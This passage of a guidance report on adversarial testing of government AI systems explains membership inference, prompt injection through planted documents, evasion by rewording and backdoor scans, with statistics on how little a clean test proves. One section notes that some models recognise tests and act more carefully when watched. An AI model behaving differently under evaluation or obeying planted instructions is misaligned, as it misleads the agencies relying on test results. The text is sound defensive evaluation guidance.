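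If the results are bad, the unit can remove duplicates, use LoRA or train for fewer passes, though fewer passes may not be enough. In one test by Ilić and colleagues, the attack identified 54.1% of training texts after one pass and 90.2% after three, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The safest choice is to leave the most sensitive files out of the training data and let authorised staff retrieve them. The unit can then withdraw access to a file in seconds, whereas removing a file's influence from a model may mean retraining it.

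### When only the supplier has the data

An agency that buys a finished model usually can't test properly for membership inference, because it doesn't know which records were used in training. If the data are secret, as with the vehicle detector, the agency can ask the supplier for a random sample of training records and a matching sample of held-out records. If the supplier can't release these samples, the agency's testers could run the attack on the supplier's premises. Otherwise, the agency can ask for the values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, what counts as one record, and the results of a planted-record audit.

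The agency may also want to know whether a supplier trained on files it had promised only to process. The signal from one file is usually too weak to tell, but *Excess Separability* (2026) explains that pooling many files makes the question much easier to answer. If training shifted each file's score by a tenth of a standard deviation, one file's score would reveal almost nothing, but across 2,000 files and 2,000 comparable ones the supplier never had, the average difference would be about three times its standard error.

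Comparing a model's scores on files the supplier received with its scores on files the agency withheld is reliable only if the two sets are closely matched, so the agency should prepare both before handing anything over. It can write pairs of similar invented files, send the supplier one from each pair at random, and keep the other. If the supplier's next model scores the sent files noticeably higher than the withheld ones, the agency has good evidence that the sent files were used for training.

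## From test results to a decision

Suppose the head of the police unit receives the report on the seized-document sorter. The sorter met its limits on unaltered documents. By rewording documents, the blind team hid 2 of the 100 scoring documents, within the limit of 3, but the informed team hid 14, over the limit of 10. No planted line hid more than 2 documents, and none made the sorter look up a name in 2,000 runs. The scanners found no backdoor, and no file stalled the queue for long. Because the sorter failed one limit, the plan still requires detectives to read everything. The head must also decide how far to trust the good results, since they are the reason for using the sorter.

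### How much a clean result supports

An attack that never worked in a test may still work sometimes. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Testers can find the value of $p$ at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

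For 300 attempts, $p$ is 0.99%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%.

An attacker may get more than one attempt, though. A suspect who gets only one try at each document still gets 10,000 tries if the laptop holds 10,000 files. With a 1% chance each time, the probability of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. If the official wants 95% confidence that an attacker with 100 attempts has at most a 5% chance of ever succeeding, the testers need about 5,840 attempts without a single success, or roughly 58 for every attempt the attacker can make.

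Small numbers of successes also leave a wide margin of error. The blind team hid 2 documents out of 100, but the true rate could be as high as 6%. The unit could have been 95% confident that the rate was below 3% only if the team had hidden none.

The 2,000 runs without a name lookup weren't independent, because the teams used only 20 different lines and pasted each into 100 documents. The runs are therefore weaker evidence than the formula's bound of 0.15% suggests. They show fairly well that those 20 lines don't work, but for estimating what share of all possible lines would work, the sample is 20 and the bound is 14%.

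Even the 14% figure holds only if the teams drew their lines at random from everything an attacker might write. Suppose ten of 10,000 possible wordings work every time. Testers who try 300 at random have a 74% chance of missing all ten, and they would correctly report a success rate below 1%. An opponent who finds one of the ten will use it in every file and succeed every time. The government's hijacking tests understated the risk in the same way when they used standard attacks.

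No formula covers the attacks that nobody tried, so the official has to judge those from how skilled the testers were, what access they had, and whether they were still finding new weaknesses when time ran out. Asking for the date of each successful attack helps with the last of these. If the informed team hid 9 of its 14 documents in the last three days, it would probably have hidden more in a fourth week.

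A successful attack is easier to interpret than a failed one. If a planted instruction works, and works again when someone repeats it, that shows that this version of the system has the weakness. The remaining question is whether a real opponent could use it.

### When a defence makes another result worse

Fixing the weakness may not clearly improve the system, because making a model more robust usually makes it somewhat less accurate. Vassilev points out that robustness also conflicts with explainability, so organisations have to decide which of these properties to prioritise for each system.

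Adversarial training, the usual defence against evasion, can also weaken privacy. It adds attacked inputs with the right labels to the training data. Song, Shokri and Mittal's *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) explains why this can help someone work out which records a model trained on. The model learns to resist attacks on its training examples much better than attacks on new ones. Under attack, one such model correctly labelled 96% of its training examples but only 47% of new examples.

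That gap is enough for a crude membership inference attack. The attacker alters a candidate record and, if the model still labels it correctly, guesses that the record was in the training data. This guess is right for 96% of training records and 53% of new ones, or 74.5% overall if there are equal numbers of each, compared with 50% for random guessing. But the false-positive rate is 47%, so if the attacker initially thought there was a 1% chance that a record was in the training data, a positive result would raise that only to about 2%. An agency should worry more about what a better attack could do with the same gap.

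*Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) proves, for a simple kind of data, that adversarial training can make a model either more or less private, depending on the size of the changes used in training and the number of training examples. So an agency that hardens its vehicle detector should measure leakage before and after, at least if the footage is secret and people outside the unit will be able to query the model.

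The choice between two versions of a detector can depend on how many vehicles are disguised. Suppose the original misses 3% of ordinary vehicles and 40% of disguised ones, while the hardened version misses 6% and 15%. If every vehicle matters equally, the hardened version misses fewer overall once more than about 11% of vehicles are disguised. Even if officials see disguises on only 5% of vehicles today, the hardened version is probably the better choice, because the opponent will disguise more vehicles after noticing that disguises work, and is likely to start with the most valuable ones.

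### When a model recognises a test

A further problem is that some language models have written in their reasoning that a task looks like a test. Possible clues include invented companies, tidy inboxes and the same request 25 times in a row. If a model is more careful when those clues are present, perhaps because its training included many similar exercises, it will do better in the test than in use. The vehicle detector is less exposed to this problem because it receives little information beyond the picture, though someone who planted a backdoor could choose a trigger that appears only in real footage.

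Agents can find more clues that they are being tested than chatbots can, because they can explore their environment. NIST, NSA and CISA's October 2026 guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, advises organisations to assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations". It doesn't address test recognition, but an agent that explores a computer that thoroughly could easily find signs of a test, such as an empty mail archive or a folder called "eval".

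Testers can measure some of this by running the same attacks twice, once in an obviously artificial setting and once in a copy filled with realistic files. Suppose planted instructions work in 3 of 300 artificial runs and 15 of 300 realistic ones. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, so the official should ignore the lower figure. The higher one may still be too low, because the realistic copy may contain clues that the testers didn't notice. If the counts were 3 and 6, the test would be too small to show whether the setting mattered.

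Checking the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests takes little effort and is worth doing, but a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. A better check is to place harmless test documents in ordinary work, under the rules for live testing agreed in the plan. Until someone has done that, a claim such as "the assistant ignores planted instructions" should read "the assistant ignored them in our test environment". Doubt about whether the model recognised the test matters much less for a successful attack, because the attack exposed a weakness even though the model may have been behaving more carefully than usual.

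### The possible decisions

In the Department of Defense's process, an authorising official decides whether to approve the whole system that hosts a model. The model doesn't need its own authorisation to operate, and its test results go into the system's file. The department has no single standard for how much evidence is enough. The official isn't responsible for the model's performance but is supposed to take it into account.

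Refusing to adopt a model makes sense when an opponent could realistically cause serious harm and no restriction on the system would contain that harm. The official should compare that harm with what would happen without the model, since the work would still go to tired people or an older tool.

If a fix seems possible, the official can send the system back to the supplier. The retest should include new attacks as well as the old ones, because the supplier can train the system to resist the old ones, and a perfect score on those alone is weak evidence that the fix works. It should also repeat the tests that the system already passed, in case the fix has made those results worse.

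Approval with limits is the most likely outcome for many systems, and the American military already has a procedure for it. If a defence system has skipped steps or lacks adequate evidence, its deficiencies must be recorded in a plan with milestones, and it can receive only an "Authorization to Operate with Conditions". The conditions should address the attacks that succeeded in testing.

| Limit | What it reduces | What it leaves |
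|---|---|---|
| Fewer users | Model extraction, membership inference, direct prompt injection | Attacks through documents that outsiders wrote |
| No tools | The damage a planted instruction or a backdoor can do | Wrong or missing outputs |
| Human review | Errors a reviewer can see | Documents and vehicles that never reach the reviewer |
| Isolated network | Queries from outsiders, leaks to the internet | Insiders, backdoors, planted text |

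Officials are more likely to overrate human review than any other limit. Suppose the police detectives reread a random 5% of the documents the sorter marks irrelevant. They have a 5% chance of finding a single hidden document, and a 40% chance of finding at least one of ten. That might deter a suspect with many documents to hide, but it wouldn't protect a case that depends on one document.

The head of the police unit can fall back on the plan and use the sorter only to rank documents by priority. There will be pressure to argue that the informed team's attack was unrealistic because suspects don't know which model the police use, but the unit already knew that when it set the limit.

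Every option except refusal leaves some risk. The official should accept that risk in writing, specifically enough that someone could later prove the statement wrong: "A suspect who knows our model can push about one relevant document in seven to the bottom of the pile. We accept this until 1 June because detectives read the whole pile." The statement needs an expiry date and the name of the person responsible for the consequences. If the risk falls mainly on other people, such as a defendant whose alibi is in a misfiled email, they or their lawyers should probably know about it too.

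The defence department wants unmitigated risks tracked until someone closes them, but evasion often has no patch. In those cases, an accurate entry would stay open for the life of the system, with the limits written beside it. A manager judged by the number of closed entries won't want to leave it open.

### Using another agency's results

An official may be able to avoid part of this work by relying on another organisation's tests. The Department of Defense calls this reciprocity, and it is meant to cut repeated testing and paperwork. The official's organisation reviews the other's test results, security file, purchase documents and development process, then checks that they meet the needs of the new use. The department warns that poor sharing of this evidence would delay wide adoption.

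The second agency should ask for the attacks as well as the report. Rerunning 500 saved attacks on its own copy may take an afternoon, and any difference in the results is a sign that the two systems are less similar than assumed.

An agency can rely more on another agency's failed tests than on its passed ones. If another agency's testers hijacked an assistant in an hour, a new buyer of the same version should assume that it has the same weakness until its own tests suggest otherwise. A pass depends on the whole setup the first testers used, and a change to any part of that setup can invalidate some of the result.

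| Change at the second agency | Results that no longer hold | Results that may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the model on its own files | Nearly all of them, especially membership inference and backdoor scans | The origin of the original weights |
| Connects email or a database | Prompt injection, runaway costs | Backdoor scans of the weights |
| Gives outsiders a login | Any decision to skip extraction or membership inference | Tests with documents planted by outsiders |
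| Faces a more capable opponent | Passes against weaker attackers | Failures |

Security approvals of a hosting service cover the computers and the company that runs them. They are easy to mistake for a test of the model, but they provide no evidence that it resists a planted instruction. For example, a service authorised under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, can automatically host the defence department's public information. It needs extra controls for anything more sensitive, but those also cover only the service.

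### Monitoring and incidents

After approval, monitoring has to cover what the test couldn't. The Department of Defense requires monitoring in most cases, but its 2025 guide largely leaves it to future standards to define how often to check a model's performance and what result should trigger an alert. The guide also warns that an attacker can send queries designed to make monitoring so expensive that defenders are tempted to reduce it.

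Monitoring by random sample follows the same arithmetic as testing. If the police unit rereads 300 random documents a week from the irrelevant pile and finds nothing relevant, it can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the pile is relevant. In a pile of 40,000, the sorter could still have missed nearly 400 relevant documents. Sampling will therefore catch a sorter that is failing on many kinds of document, but will probably miss one that a suspect has fooled about six files. The unit should also keep rerunning its saved attacks, because they test for that weakness directly.

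The October guidance on incidents groups its voluntary practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Much of the preparation would suit any agency that runs agents:

- give each agent only the access its task needs, and list the network addresses it may reach;
- build a way to stop an agent quickly, and have people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them;
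- define in advance what counts as an incident or a near miss, and hold drills;
- set up a channel through which outsiders can report that an agent has affected them.

The later practices include keeping evidence, checking that the agent is contained before restarting it, and notifying the government. NSA (2026) urges every organisation that uses AI to adopt the guidance and considers it particularly important for people who protect national security systems.

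However, the guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA has a large gap for adversarial attacks. It is written mainly for companies that train or evaluate powerful agents, and the control incidents it covers are "uninstructed" actions, which neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. It treats an action caused by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor as instructed. If an agent emails case files to a stranger because an attacker planted an instruction in a document, that isn't primarily a control incident under this definition. It is still a cybersecurity incident under NIST's older and broader definition, so the agency's ordinary procedure should apply.

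When the alarm goes off, staff will see that an agent sent the files, but they won't know whether an attack caused it. Finding out may take days of work on the logs. An agency would do better to have one procedure for both cases, in which staff stop the agent, save the full input and the exact version of the system, and investigate the cause later. If the cause turns out to be an attack, the saved input becomes the first item in the retest.

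More suitable guidance may be coming. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, introduces a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants, and this one does include attacks on AI systems. It lists as future work an update of NIST's main incident response guidelines and a clearer division of duties between developers, deployers and users. An agency that adopts a model this winter will have to write down that division itself, preferably in the contract.

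### Publishing the results

Whoever runs a good adversarial test has information that other buyers want. A small police force can't spare 45 person-days to test each model it considers, and a published report might help it avoid a bad purchase. Publication also lets outside researchers find mistakes in the method, and it gives suppliers a reason to fix flaws that customers can read about.

An opponent can also read the test report. A working example of an attack could be useful even against systems the testers never saw. Even a report without examples may reveal which model an agency uses and what it worries about. The Department of Defense treats test results as sensitive enough that staff must dispose of them properly, along with the weights and data, when they retire a system.

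The United States has recently moved towards secrecy. In June 2026, officials directed CAISI, the federal testing centre, to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the president's new executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to a Wall Street Journal story with unnamed sources. The centre still published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July. But in November the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had begun asking why. The White House didn't answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre.

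There is a reasonable case for the pause. The executive order's assessment of hacking ability is classified, and a public report from another part of government could reveal its methods or help an adversary choose which model to steal. The centre is also small and could use more prominence and money, which some people think closer ties to the White House could bring, according to ABC News.

The argument against keeping results secret is that buyers lose one of the few public sources with no product to sell. In a June letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) credited the centre with a leading role in publicly showing how Chinese models compare with American ones, and mentioned its published research on security vulnerabilities. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. If the results were secret, outsiders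 would find such changes hard to notice because they would have nothing to compare the results with.

Secrecy now covers the rules for testing as well as the results. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined in November to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing programme, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. Describing a testing process in general terms seems unlikely to help an attacker much, so the argument for hiding working attacks doesn't justify keeping such a description secret.

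As a compromise, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE's check that programme's assessments, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. At present, the NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it. The research centres have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. The proposal concerns tests of hacking ability, but an agency could use the same arrangement for adversarial tests it can't publish.

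For most adversarial tests, the agency could publish the model's version, the types of attack, the number of attempts and the success rates, and share the working attacks only with cleared agencies and the supplier. It could also withhold the success rates until the supplier has had time to respond. Secrecy is least useful for open-weight models, because an opponent can download the model and repeat the test, while a small police force probably can't. It is more useful when only the agency has the system, as with the vehicle detector, and few outside buyers could use those results anyway.
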